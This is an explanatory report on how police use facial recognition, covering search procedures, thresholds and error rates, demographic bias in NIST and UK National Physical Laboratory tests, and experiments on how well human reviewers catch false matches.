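# Facial recognition in criminal justice: misidentification, databases, law and hazard analysis

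## How police use facial recognition to identify people

Facial recognition software estimates how alike two faces are. Phones and passport gates use it to compare a person's face with one stored picture and confirm that they are who they claim to be. Police usually use it for a harder task, which is to identify someone whose name they do not know. They search a picture of that person, called the probe image, against a large store of named pictures, called the gallery, to get a suggestion of who it might be.

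*Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a factsheet from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, describes three ways British police use the technology to identify people. In a retrospective search, staff run a search after the event using a stored image, such as a frame from a security camera. In live facial recognition, cameras scan the faces of passers-by against a watchlist, a small gallery of people the police are looking for. In an operator-initiated check, an officer photographs the person in front of them and runs the search from a phone.

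Police use facial recognition mainly to find suspects. After a man followed a woman off a bus and attacked her, South Wales Police searched images from bus and street cameras and arrested him within 48 hours. Police also use the software to identify the dead, find missing people and locate people wanted by the courts. A live camera helped South Wales Police find a missing 14-year-old girl at risk of exploitation, and a facial recognition check on a phone gave officers the name and medical details of a barely conscious man who had jumped from a bridge. The Home Office picked these cases because they went well, so they show the range of uses but not how often searches succeed.

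### From a camera frame to an arrest

The Major Cities Chiefs Association, which represents police chiefs in large American cities, described each stage of a retrospective search in its 2021 guide *Facial Recognition in Modern Policing*. The guide describes what police and software vendors consider good practice, but departments can do less than it recommends.

Suppose a shop camera records a theft. A detective picks a frame that shows the thief's face and submits it with the case details. The Association wants the request to go to a trained examiner not otherwise involved in the investigation. Before seeing any results, the examiner isolates the face and decides whether the image is good enough to search. This order matters because many systems return candidates even for extremely poor images. A blurred face resembles a lot of people, and an examiner who has already seen a plausible candidate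 may start finding similarities that the image cannot support. In 2020, examiners in one large American city judged only 49.8% of more than 1,000 requests fit to search.

Someone may also edit the probe image before the search. Edits range from cropping the image or brightening a dark frame to more drastic changes, such as turning a face towards the camera or filling in a hidden part. *Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition* (Peterson, Jackson and colleagues, 2023), a study for the research institute RAND, lists "image alterations" among the practices whose effect on accuracy may be hard to understand without common standards. The more of the face an editor invents, the more the search relies on guesswork instead of the person's actual appearance.

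The software then finds the face in the image and converts it into a template, a list of numbers. In current systems a neural network typically does the conversion. Its developers have trained it on many photographs so that two pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The gallery images have been through the same conversion, so the software compares lists of numbers and not the photographs themselves. For each gallery image it calculates a similarity score, its number for how alike the two faces are. A common method treats the two templates as vectors *a* and *b* and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

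*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows. Vendors may rescale it, so scores from different products are not directly comparable.

The software ranks the gallery images by score and returns the highest-scoring ones, called the candidate list, for a person to review. The Association advises examiners to request as many candidates as they have time to compare. Examiners can narrow the search by age or other descriptors, but an error in the gallery's records could then exclude the right person.

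The examiner first discards the obvious mismatches, then compares each remaining candidate with the probe image feature by feature, a method examiners call morphological analysis. The examiner looks for similarities specific enough to put into words, ideally in two or three parts of the face. A matching nose, ear and mouth count for more than several matching details of one ear. If two candidates still match after this comparison, the Association advises reporting no lead.

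A second examiner then reviews the finding. The Association allows this reviewer either to read the first examiner's report or to run the whole search again. Reading the report is the weaker check because the reviewer already knows the first examiner's conclusion.

Detectives should treat a facial recognition match as an investigative lead, which is a reason to look into someone but not proof of identity or grounds for arrest. The Association says agencies should treat results "as tips/leads only", and the Home Office says a retrospective match is "only ever one piece of intelligence". The software does not enforce this rule, and several documented wrongful arrests began with officers who gave a match more weight than that.

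The detective now needs corroboration, and the best kind does not depend on the suspect's face, such as phone location records or the stolen goods. American detectives often use a photo lineup instead. They show a witness photographs of the suspect and several fillers, people they know to be innocent. But the software selected the suspect because he looks like the person on camera, and a witness who remembers the thief's face may pick him out for the same reason, even if he was in another city at the time. Peterson and colleagues raise the open question of whether the searches increase similarity enough to contribute to misidentifications.

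The Association's advice is slightly at odds with one of its success stories. It suggests reminding investigators not to rely strictly on a lineup to establish probable cause, the American legal standard for an arrest. But in the success story, about a series of violent robberies, the only confirmation it specifies is that several victims chose the same man from a photo lineup.

In the United States, a detective who thinks the evidence is sufficient usually then submits a sworn statement asking a judge for an arrest warrant. The Association says arrest documents should disclose the use of facial recognition where applicable. In England and Wales, an officer with reasonable grounds for suspicion can often arrest without a warrant.

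### Scores, thresholds and errors

A similarity score measures how alike two images are. A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that they show the same person, because that chance also depends on things the score doesn't measure, above all whether the person sought is in the gallery.

To turn scores into results, the operator sets a threshold, the score below which the software returns no match. Three error rates describe what follows:

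- The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold.
- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are *not* in the gallery that still return someone at or above the threshold.
- The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people who *are* in the gallery that fail to return them.

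The first rate is per comparison, and the other two are per search. Changing the threshold raises one of the search rates and lowers the other. In the invented figures below, police run 1,000 searches for people who are in the gallery and another 1,000 for people who are not.

| Threshold | People in the gallery whom the search misses | False negative identification rate | Searches for absent people that return someone | False positive identification rate |
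|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 1% | 400 | 40% |
| 0.60 | 30 | 3% | 120 | 12% |
| 0.70 | 90 | 9% | 20 | 2% |
| 0.80 | 240 | 24% | 2 | 0.2% |

The right row in the table depends on the search. A police force looking for a murderer may accept many false candidates to avoid a miss, provided somebody has time to reject them. Better software improves both columns, but the operator still has to choose a row.

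At the threshold in the 0.60 row, if the person sought is in the gallery in 900 of 1,000 searches, the software finds 873 of them. It also returns a stranger in 12 of the other 100 searches, so about one result in 74 is wrong. If the person is in the gallery in only 100 of the 1,000 searches, the same software at the same threshold finds 97 and returns a stranger 108 times, so more than half the results are wrong. These figures ignore searches in which a stranger also passes the threshold when the right person is in the gallery. Police rarely know in advance which of these two cases is closer to their own.

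Larger galleries also produce more wrong matches. If *f* is the false match rate and *N* the number of gallery images, a search for someone who is not in the gallery will return *f* × *N* wrong images on average. The Association cites laboratory tests of one-to-one comparison with the threshold set to allow one false match in 100,000. The Police National Database, which British forces share, holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. At that false match rate, a search of the database for someone who is not in it would return about 165 wrong images on average. Figures for one-to-one comparison, such as unlocking a phone, are therefore a poor guide to how accurate a search of a national database will be.

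Police can also run a retrospective search with a very low threshold, or none, and take the top 20 or 50 images whatever their scores. Someone then always ranks first, even if the person police are looking for is not in the gallery. If the shop thief has never been arrested and the gallery contains only arrest photographs, the software still ranks every image and puts the person who looks most like the thief at the top. The larger the gallery, the closer that resemblance is likely to be. Police cannot tell from the ranking that the thief is missing from the gallery.

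The National Academies' *Equity, Privacy, Civil Liberties, Human Rights, and Governance* points out that only people whose pictures are in the gallery can be matched, correctly or falsely, so it matters a good deal whose pictures police keep.

The Association argues that the software cannot by itself produce a false match in a search of this kind, because the examiner decides whether there is a match. That is reasonable as a matter of definition, but a system without a threshold returns at least one candidate even when the person sought is not in the database, so its false positive identification rate is 100%. The examiner must then recognize when none of the candidates is the right person.

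### Live cameras and phone checks

In live facial recognition, the police start with a list of people they are looking for and wait for one of them to walk past. The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes the procedure. Officers draw up a watchlist for each operation, put up signs and point a camera at the street from a van or a lamppost. The software makes a template of each passing face and compares it with the watchlist. If none of the comparisons scores high enough, the software immediately deletes the passer-by's biometric data. The police delete the watchlist when the operation ends.

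The threshold matters far more when police scan passers-by against a watchlist, because almost everyone scanned is not on the list and no examiner could review a candidate list for each person. POST reports that some police systems use a threshold of 0.6 and disregard anything lower, but that number can't be interpreted without the error rates it produces. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, one false match per 100,000 comparisons would produce a false alert for roughly one passer-by in ten, making the system useless on a busy street. Real settings are much stricter. The Home Office cites a laboratory finding of at worst one false alert per 6,000 people for a list of that size.

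When a face passes the threshold, the system sends nearby officers the camera image and the watchlist image side by side. The officers must decide whether the two match and whether to approach before the person walks away. An examiner working on a retrospective search, by contrast, can spend an afternoon on the comparison and ask a colleague to repeat it. If the officers approach, they immediately stop and question the person in the street, and may arrest them. A wrongly flagged person may be able to correct the mistake on the spot by proving who they are, whereas a person wrongly named in a retrospective search may not know about it until detectives arrive.

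American police chiefs are much more restrictive about this use. The Association advises against real-time identification from video except in the most exigent circumstances or with explicit legal authority.

An operator-initiated check begins with someone an officer has already stopped or come to help. *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* (Wilding and Dathan, 2026) reports that officers typically use it when a person refuses to give a name or seems to have given a false one. The gallery searched is more like the one used in a retrospective search than a watchlist. *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (Crow's Nest, 2026), citing The Independent, reports that 100 officers in a six-month trial can photograph suspects without their consent and search about one million custody images.

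An officer's photograph of someone they have stopped is usually better than a security-camera frame, because the officer is close to the person and can take another. The app still needs a similarity threshold, because many people who are stopped have no custody photograph, and without a threshold it would return the stranger who looks most similar. Review takes moments, and the reviewer is likely to be the officer whose suspicion prompted the check. The American guide's process for retrospective searches is meant to avoid this. However, the officer can compare the result with the person in front of them and ask questions. A correct match can spare someone a trip to the police station, or show that they are wanted, in which case the officer may arrest them on the spot.

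These modes are already becoming harder to distinguish. West Midlands Police told Wilding and Dathan that it takes images from officers' body-worn cameras and searches them "in real time". The force's ethics committee has also discussed a phone app and drones.

### How far the use has spread

Every police force in England and Wales now uses retrospective search. POST counts 252,798 such searches in 2024, and by December 2025 the Home Office reported more than 25,000 a month on the national database. Police in Scotland and Northern Ireland use facial recognition only for retrospective search.

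Live use started from a much lower base and has grown faster. Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* analysed police records and found that forces deployed their vans at least 256 times in 2024, up from 63 the year before, and scanned nearly 4.7 million faces. That figure counts every face that passes a camera, so it may include the same commuter many times. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live recognition. The Home Office had announced 40 more vans that January, which Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* calculates would bring the total to 50, enough for one per force. The Metropolitan Police also planned to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, after a pilot on lampposts in Croydon, south London, according to SC Media's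 *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

Phone checks are at an earlier stage. South Wales and Gwent Police have adopted them, Merseyside Police put the app on 125 officers' phones in one pilot area, and the London trial began in 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) sets out the government's plan, announced in November 2026, to write a specific law for police facial recognition and create a watchdog to oversee it, but forces have expanded their use of the technology without waiting for either.

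Much less is known about police use of facial recognition in the United States. The National Academies found no comprehensive data on how often American police use it or how often it plays a part in an arrest. One vendor, Clearview AI, has a gallery of more than 30 billion images collected from the internet. It claimed 3,100 law enforcement agencies as customers in 2021 and reported in March 2023 that American police had used its database nearly a million times.

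## Laboratory tests of the matching software

Police often never learn for certain who was in a probe image, so they cannot reliably count the software's errors. Laboratory staff can, because they choose the photographs and know the correct result of every search before they run it.

### How a one-to-many test works

The best-known tests come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests software that developers submit. In its one-to-many tests, as in a police search, the software compares one probe image with a whole gallery. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that testers assemble a gallery and run two kinds of search against it. They measure the false negative identification rate with probe images of people who have another photograph in the gallery, and the false positive identification rate with images of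 people who have none there.

NIST reports accuracy in two ways. The first ignores the threshold and measures how often the right person is at the top of the ranked list, which suits police investigations where an examiner reviews the candidates. The second applies a high threshold, which suits automatic uses such as boarding an aircraft. Ranking tests include only searches for people who are in the gallery, so a score close to 100% does not measure false positives.

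### NIST's latest results

The best products have been very accurate by the ranking measure for some years. In early 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, software from the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of faces in a test with 12 million mugshots. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in all of NIST's mugshot tests, including one with a gallery of 12 million people. It also said it had cut its errors by more than 40% since 2025 in a test that matches visa photographs with border photographs. The company was advertising its own results, but the ranking is NIST's.

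Other developers are close behind. In August, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between developers were narrowing and that developers now competed on scale, on matching faces in profile and on real-world performance. A month later, an almost unknown American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, rose sharply in the rankings (Singal, 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*).

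Products differ much more in how they spread their false positives across groups of people. For its demographic test, NIST uses a gallery of 727,975 border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 adults and searches it with 858,098 good-quality photographs from application offices. It has no record of anyone's ethnicity, so it uses country of birth and picks countries with little recent migration from other continents. The eight groups are women and men from Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia. NIST sets each product's threshold so that one in 500 searches for East European women who are not in the gallery returns a stranger, and applies the same threshold to the other groups.

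In one NIST example, the false positive identification rate for East Asian women is about 200 times the rate for East European women. In another, the rate for West African women is about 19 times the East European rate. But NIST also points to a product for which no group has more than three times that rate.

Part of these gaps comes from the gallery, which contains 94,115 East Asian women and only 10,675 West African women, so a search for an East Asian woman has more chances to hit someone who looks like her. NIST roughly corrects for this by dividing each group's rate by the number of people from that group in the gallery, which approximates the false match rate for a single comparison. After the correction, the rate for West African women is about 4 times the rate for East European women with one product and about 60 times with another.

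Most false matches are between people of the same sex and region of birth. NIST finds that a search is perhaps 10 to 100 times less likely to return a stranger who differs in sex or region of birth than one who shares both. So when police search for a black woman who is not in the gallery, anyone falsely matched is usually another black woman.

Across products, NIST still finds more false positives for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young. It reported largely the same pattern in 2019, although some developers have since reduced the differences. NIST blames developers for training their software on photographs that were not varied enough and for not training it to equalize false positives between groups. The differences in missed matches are much smaller.

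### The British test of the Police National Database software

NIST's results show that products vary widely, so a police force needs results for the version it uses. British forces got them from a test that the Home Office commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, published in December 2025, examines version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan, the software that searches the Police National Database. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that Cognitec released this version in 2020 and has updated the software several times since.

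The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, which the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022. Some volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras, and others were teenage police cadets. Each posed for a custody-style portrait and for pictures taken with an ordinary camera and with the kind of phone that officers carry. Nearly all also took selfies. To make a realistic gallery, the laboratory added about 180,000 real custody photographs of some 116,000 people, with roughly 30,000 images each of Asian women, Asian men, black women, black men, white women and white men. It then ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's portrait in the gallery and 3,914 with it removed.

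When the volunteer was in the gallery and the laboratory applied no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. It ranked that person second in two others and could not process the face in the remaining one. So this software rarely misses someone in the gallery, provided the photograph is good.

The results of searches for volunteers who were not in the database depended heavily on the threshold. The last five columns of the table below give the false positive identification rate, first for everyone and then by group.

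| Threshold | People in the gallery whom the search missed | Everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

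The laboratory compared the groups at 0.80 because there were too few errors at 0.85 to tell a real difference from chance. When the person searched for was not in the database, the software at 0.80 returned a stranger in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. Black women accounted for almost all of the errors in the last group, with a rate of 9.9% compared with 0.4% for black men. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for people aged 42 and over (0.1%).

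Some of these figures are imprecise. The rate for white people corresponds to about one wrong search in the whole test, so a ratio such as "a hundred times higher" could easily have come out at fifty or two hundred. The rate for black women is based on 60 volunteers, and its standard error implies a plausible range of roughly 5% to 15%. Even the low end of that range is far above the rate for white people, and the laboratory calculates that ethnic differences this large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

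A false match in a retrospective search harms the person in the gallery, whom police may now investigate, rather than the person in the probe image, who may be the offender. The laboratory therefore also estimated who would appear at the top of wrong candidate lists if the people police searched for demographically resembled the people they arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, black women would be 9% of the wrong top candidates, but they are only about 1% of the arrests in the laboratory's figures. Asian men would be 27%, against about 7% of arrests, and white men would be 29%, against 69%.

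The laboratory also found that the mix of people police search for can affect these shares more than bias in the software does. With equal numbers of searches for each group, black women would make up 37% of the wrong top candidates at the same threshold. A force could therefore put one group under suspicion far more often by searching for that group more, even if its software had little bias.

### Why the gap depends on the threshold

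When the person in the probe image is not in the gallery, the highest similarity score belongs to a stranger, and the search returns that stranger if the score reaches the threshold. With the Cognitec software, these scores tended to be higher for black women than for white women, but none reached 0.90, so at that threshold the searches returned no strangers for either group.

When the operator lowers the threshold to 0.80, it falls below many of the black women's highest wrong scores but stays above nearly all of the white women's, so the rates are 9.9% for black women and 0.1% for white women. At 0.70 it also falls below some of the white women's scores, and the rates rise to 71.6% and 14.9%. The ratio between the rates shrinks from about 100 to about 5, but the difference grows from 10 to 57 percentage points. With no threshold, the rate is 100% for everyone and this particular gap disappears.

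People can cite the same test to claim that the software is a hundred times worse for black women or that it treats all groups alike, and neither claim means much without the threshold used.

A higher threshold also causes more misses, and these too are spread unevenly across groups. At 0.90, the Cognitec software missed 2.1% of Asian volunteers, 8.7% of white volunteers and 13.1% of black volunteers. In a criminal investigation, though, a miss mainly deprives the police of a lead, while a false match can lead detectives to an innocent person. NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the most false positives, since a system usually cannot change its threshold according to who is in the photograph.

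### The dispute over the threshold

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used internal documents to reconstruct how police chiefs responded to the laboratory's findings. The chiefs learned of the findings in September 2024, more than a year before the public saw the figures. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces across the UK, then ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The order lasted only until the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The documents describe both a reduction in bias and a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

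The percentages that Wilding and Boffey report do not show how many of the lost matches were correct, so it is hard to say how much useful information the police lost. In the laboratory, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 reduced the share of correct matches only from 99.8% to 91.9%. If real searches behaved like that, a fall from 56% to 14% would mean that most of the lost matches were wrong, and that the forces were mainly complaining about losing false leads. But real probe images are worse than the laboratory's, and a poor photograph of the right person gets a lower score, so the higher threshold may have removed many correct matches too. To find out, police would have needed to follow up a sample of the lost matches and see how many were right.

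The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces use now. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test says that, at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's figures, the rate is that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, which suggests that forces use a setting in that range. At 0.80 the software returns a stranger in about one in ten searches for black women who are not in the gallery, and at 0.75 in well over a third. The Home Office describes the problem as one that arises "in a limited set of circumstances", which understates it if those circumstances include the setting police use every day.

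In *Police*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026) explained that one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council. The Home Office issues no guidance on it. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had no part in the decision. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), issued on 5 December, the ICO says it heard of the bias only in the week before, and calls this disappointing given its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

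The government's main defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check every match. According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had also reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025. But a wrong match can lead police to question someone without arresting them, and nobody knows how often that has happened.

### The replacement software

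The Home Office has bought new software from Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same photographs. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports no errors over a wide range of thresholds. Idemia scores matches on a different scale from Cognitec. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a wrong one was 3,051, so any threshold between them separated all correct matches from all wrong ones in every group.

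Outside that range, differences between groups reappear. At a threshold of 2,010, the software returned a false match in 9.1% of searches for black women who were not in the database and 3.2% of those for white women who were not in it. The sample was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the ethnic differences at that setting. At 7,727, which is stricter than necessary, the software missed 9.8% of black women and 4.7% of black men.

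This is a large improvement, and it undercuts the idea that police must accept the old system's bias to find suspects. However, when a test records no errors in *n* independent trials, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which is about one in 1,300 for 3,914 searches. The real uncertainty is greater because the searches show only 401 people and so are not independent.

Police could also lose the benefit by choosing a lower threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says the department will base its recommended settings on the laboratory's evidence and other sources, and that police can consider changes later as a matter of operational policy. A dispute like the one in 2024 could therefore happen again.

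In March 2026 Jones said that police would test the new system "in the coming months", after which the government would decide whether to roll it out. In November the police inspectorate still reported bias against ethnic minorities in the software used for retrospective searches, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). This suggests that the new system had not yet replaced that software when the inspectors did their inspection.

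### Tests of live systems

The 2022 photographs came from an earlier study of a different product, NEC's NeoFace, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested NeoFace for live cameras, retrospective searches and phone checks. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (Science & Technology in Policing, 2023) explains that the two forces already knew from NIST that the software performed well in general, but wanted to know how it performed in operational conditions.

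The Home Office's figure for live use is at worst one false alert per 6,000 people checked against a watchlist of 10,000, or about one false match per 60 million comparisons. The Cognitec software, at a threshold of 0.80, produced false positives in 2.7% of searches against 180,000 images, or about one per 7 million comparisons. The live setting was therefore roughly nine times stricter per comparison, though this is only a rough estimate because the images and the mix of people differed between the two products.

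NIST uses a hypothetical casino to show how false matches add up. The casino compares 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 known cheats, with its software set to make one false match per million comparisons. Each visitor has a one in 2,000 chance of triggering a false alarm, so staff can expect five false alarms a day.

Good results for NEC's software are not evidence that another supplier's software works well. Biometric Update reports that Essex Police stopped its live deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, and that evaluations of Corsight's live software followed. Science & Technology in Policing's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* describes a test of one version, which the national police bodies commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory. It would have been better for Essex to settle these questions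 before deploying the cameras.

### Gallery size and the chance that a candidate is right

The laboratory's gallery held 180,000 images, about a hundredth as many as the Police National Database. The Home Office says the database holds approximately 19 million custody images, while POST gives 16.5 million facial records.

Suppose software has a false match rate *f* of one in a million. If a police force searches its own gallery of 24,000 images for someone who is not in it, the expected number of false matches is

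*f* × *N* = 0.000001 × 24,000 = 0.024

The same calculation gives 19 for a gallery of 19 million. An examiner will probably see nobody in the first search, but will see about 19 people in the second who resemble the suspect, all innocent of the crime.

The probability that a search returns at least one stranger is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

which is about 2.4% for the smaller gallery and practically 100% for the larger. This formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, meaning that a false match with one gallery image makes a false match with another no more or less likely. Real galleries break that assumption. Many people have several custody photographs, and a probe image that resembles one of them will probably resemble the rest. False matches then come in clusters, so more searches return nobody and some return a crowd. The average of 19 does not require independence, only that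 one in a million is the right average rate for the comparisons in question.

NIST adds that the formula is wrong for some products. Some developers adjust each score according to the rest of the gallery, and others search an index without comparing the probe image with every entry. With some of these products, the false positive identification rate stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. A police force therefore has to test its own software at full scale to know how it will behave.

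With software that follows the formula, the British results would be considerably worse at national scale. At 0.80, the Cognitec software returned a stranger in 4.0% of searches for Asian people who were not in the gallery. If the gallery had ten times as many images in the same proportions, the rate would rise to 1 − 0.96^10, or about a third. The national database is around ten times larger again, but its mix of people differs from the laboratory's and its probe images are worse, so nobody can work out the true rate from the test alone.

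The number of false matches depends on the gallery's demographic makeup as well as its size. In an example from NIST, a gallery contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the software has a false match rate of one in 100,000 between women and one in 10 million between men. A thousand searches for women who are not in the gallery would produce about 200 false matches, while a thousand searches for men who are not in it would produce about 8.

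The same arithmetic gives the chance that a particular candidate is the person police are looking for. Let *p* be the probability that this person is in the gallery and *h* the probability that the software returns them if so. A search then returns *p* × *h* correct candidates on average, alongside *f* × *N* wrong ones, and the share of candidates who are correct is

*p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + *f* × *N*)

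If *p* is 50% and *h* is 99%, a candidate from the gallery of 24,000 has a 95% chance of being the right person. With the same software, threshold and probe image, a candidate from the gallery of 19 million has a 2.5% chance, or about one in 39.

Police want a national gallery because it is more likely to contain the offender, but a candidate from it can still be much less likely to be the right person. If *p* is 10% for the local gallery and 70% for the national one, the chances that a candidate is the right person are about 80% and 3.5% respectively. Even if the offender is certain to be in the national gallery, only about one candidate in 20 is the right person.

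These figures are averages over everyone the software returns. A candidate with a very high score is more likely to be the right person than one who barely passes the threshold, so the scores can help an examiner judge candidates. The operator can also raise the threshold. But to keep the expected number of false matches at 0.024 in a gallery of 19 million, the software would need a false match rate of about one in 790 million, and a threshold that strict might miss many people in poor photographs.

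### Photographs and decisions outside the tests

The National Physical Laboratory's photographs were much better than most security-camera frames. Every face was in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and for most types of image the photographer retook blurred pictures. The volunteers' probe and gallery photographs also came from the same collection in 2022, whereas a suspect's custody photograph may be many years old. Bot Mutiny reports that the police inspectorate found users of the national system had uploaded blurred images and images with several faces.

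Critics similarly complain that NIST's images are too clean to represent real use. NIST replies that the largest demographic differences, those in false positives, appear even with good photographs. Bad photographs may make these differences larger or smaller depending on the product, and researchers have not yet established which. Bad photographs clearly cause more misses, and they affect some people more than others. For instance, a camera may underexpose darker skin or catch a tall person's face at an angle. Tests with good photographs can therefore show that software is biased, but a good result is much weaker evidence that the software will work on a frame from a shop camera.

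The National Physical Laboratory tested the Cognitec and Idemia software on photographs that had only been cropped and reduced in size. The published error rates therefore do not apply to searches with more heavily edited probe images, such as those in which a detective has filled in a hidden chin or turned the face towards the camera.

The laboratory measured only what the software returns and treated any correction of bias by the operators who review the candidates as beyond its scope. Whether a falsely matched person becomes a suspect depends on how well those operators can tell similar strangers apart.

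## Experiments on human reviewers and eyewitnesses

Police usually answer concerns about false matches by pointing out that a person checks every result. In a retrospective search, an examiner compares the candidates with the probe image, and in the United States a witness may then pick the suspect out of a photo lineup. Psychologists have tested how well people do both tasks, using photographs of people whose identities the researchers know.

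### Matching the faces of strangers

People are very good at matching photographs of someone they know but much worse with strangers. According to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average person gets 10–30% of pairs of unfamiliar faces wrong in standard tests.

People who check faces for a living are not necessarily better at it. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and they matched faces no better than students did.

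A later experiment came much closer to a police search. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) searched a database of more than a million passport photographs for the eight faces most similar to each applicant. They used an earlier version of the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database. In half the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the matching face or decide it was not there.

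Students got 47.6% of the lists right, and passport staff who used the software every day got 48.1%. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%. The passport office's specialist examiners scored 69.1%. They picked the wrong person less often than the other groups did, but missed the right one about as often. Their expertise is useful for police work, where a wrong pick can lead detectives to investigate an innocent person.

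The experiment included only seven examiners, and a third of the applicants were children, whose faces change quickly. The examiners' 31% error rate is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a police examiner would be with several hours to study one adult face. Specialists did much better in a 2018 test of face pairs by Phillips and colleagues. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) reports that the professional groups averaged error rates below 10%, compared with over 30% for students, and that nine of the 87 professionals had perfect scores. Noyes (2025), in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage*, found that examiners also beat comparison groups when one face in each pair was masked.

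A specialist examiner is a real safeguard, but many searches do not have one. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites a US government audit which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training. Experience is no substitute for training, since White and colleagues found that passport staff's accuracy was unrelated to their length of service. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, and White and colleagues suggest that agencies test people's face matching before giving them the work.

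### Catching the software's false matches

Reviewers see strangers whom the software has already had difficulty telling apart, not a random sample. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested untrained people on such pairs.

The researchers used four commercial algorithms to compare good-quality portraits of about 2,100 people with each other. They sorted the highest-scoring pairs of strangers into three bands. Pairs in the lowest band would pass a threshold that allows one false match in 1,000 comparisons, but not a threshold that allows one in 10,000. Pairs in the highest band would pass a threshold of one in 100,000, but not one in a million. For each algorithm, they selected three of the most similar pairs from each band.

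Each of 801 volunteers saw 12 pairs of pictures from one algorithm, nine of them false matches and three genuine. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain the pictures showed different people to absolutely certain they showed the same person. The researchers counted "not sure" as a rejection.

The untrained volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the lowest band, about 10% in the middle band (calculated from the published sensitivity figures) and 21% in the highest, which held the hardest false matches. But they accepted only 67% of the genuine pairs. A reviewer who did that in a police search would discard a third of the correct leads. Reviewers might accept more genuine pairs in practice, because the researchers had chosen those with the lowest scores above their strictest threshold, and seeing so many mismatches may have made the volunteers readier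 to answer "different".

Edakoth and colleagues conclude that human review becomes less effective at stricter thresholds. Reviewers do miss a larger share of the false matches, but they miss far fewer in total, because a stricter threshold leaves far fewer to review. The table below applies the study's results to a million comparisons between strangers. The figures are rough, because they depend on the tested pairs being typical of their bands and on reviewers accepting 21% of pairs above the highest band.

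| False match rate at the threshold | False matches sent to reviewers | Share that reviewers accept | False matches left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9% | 88 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 11% | 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 21% | 2 |

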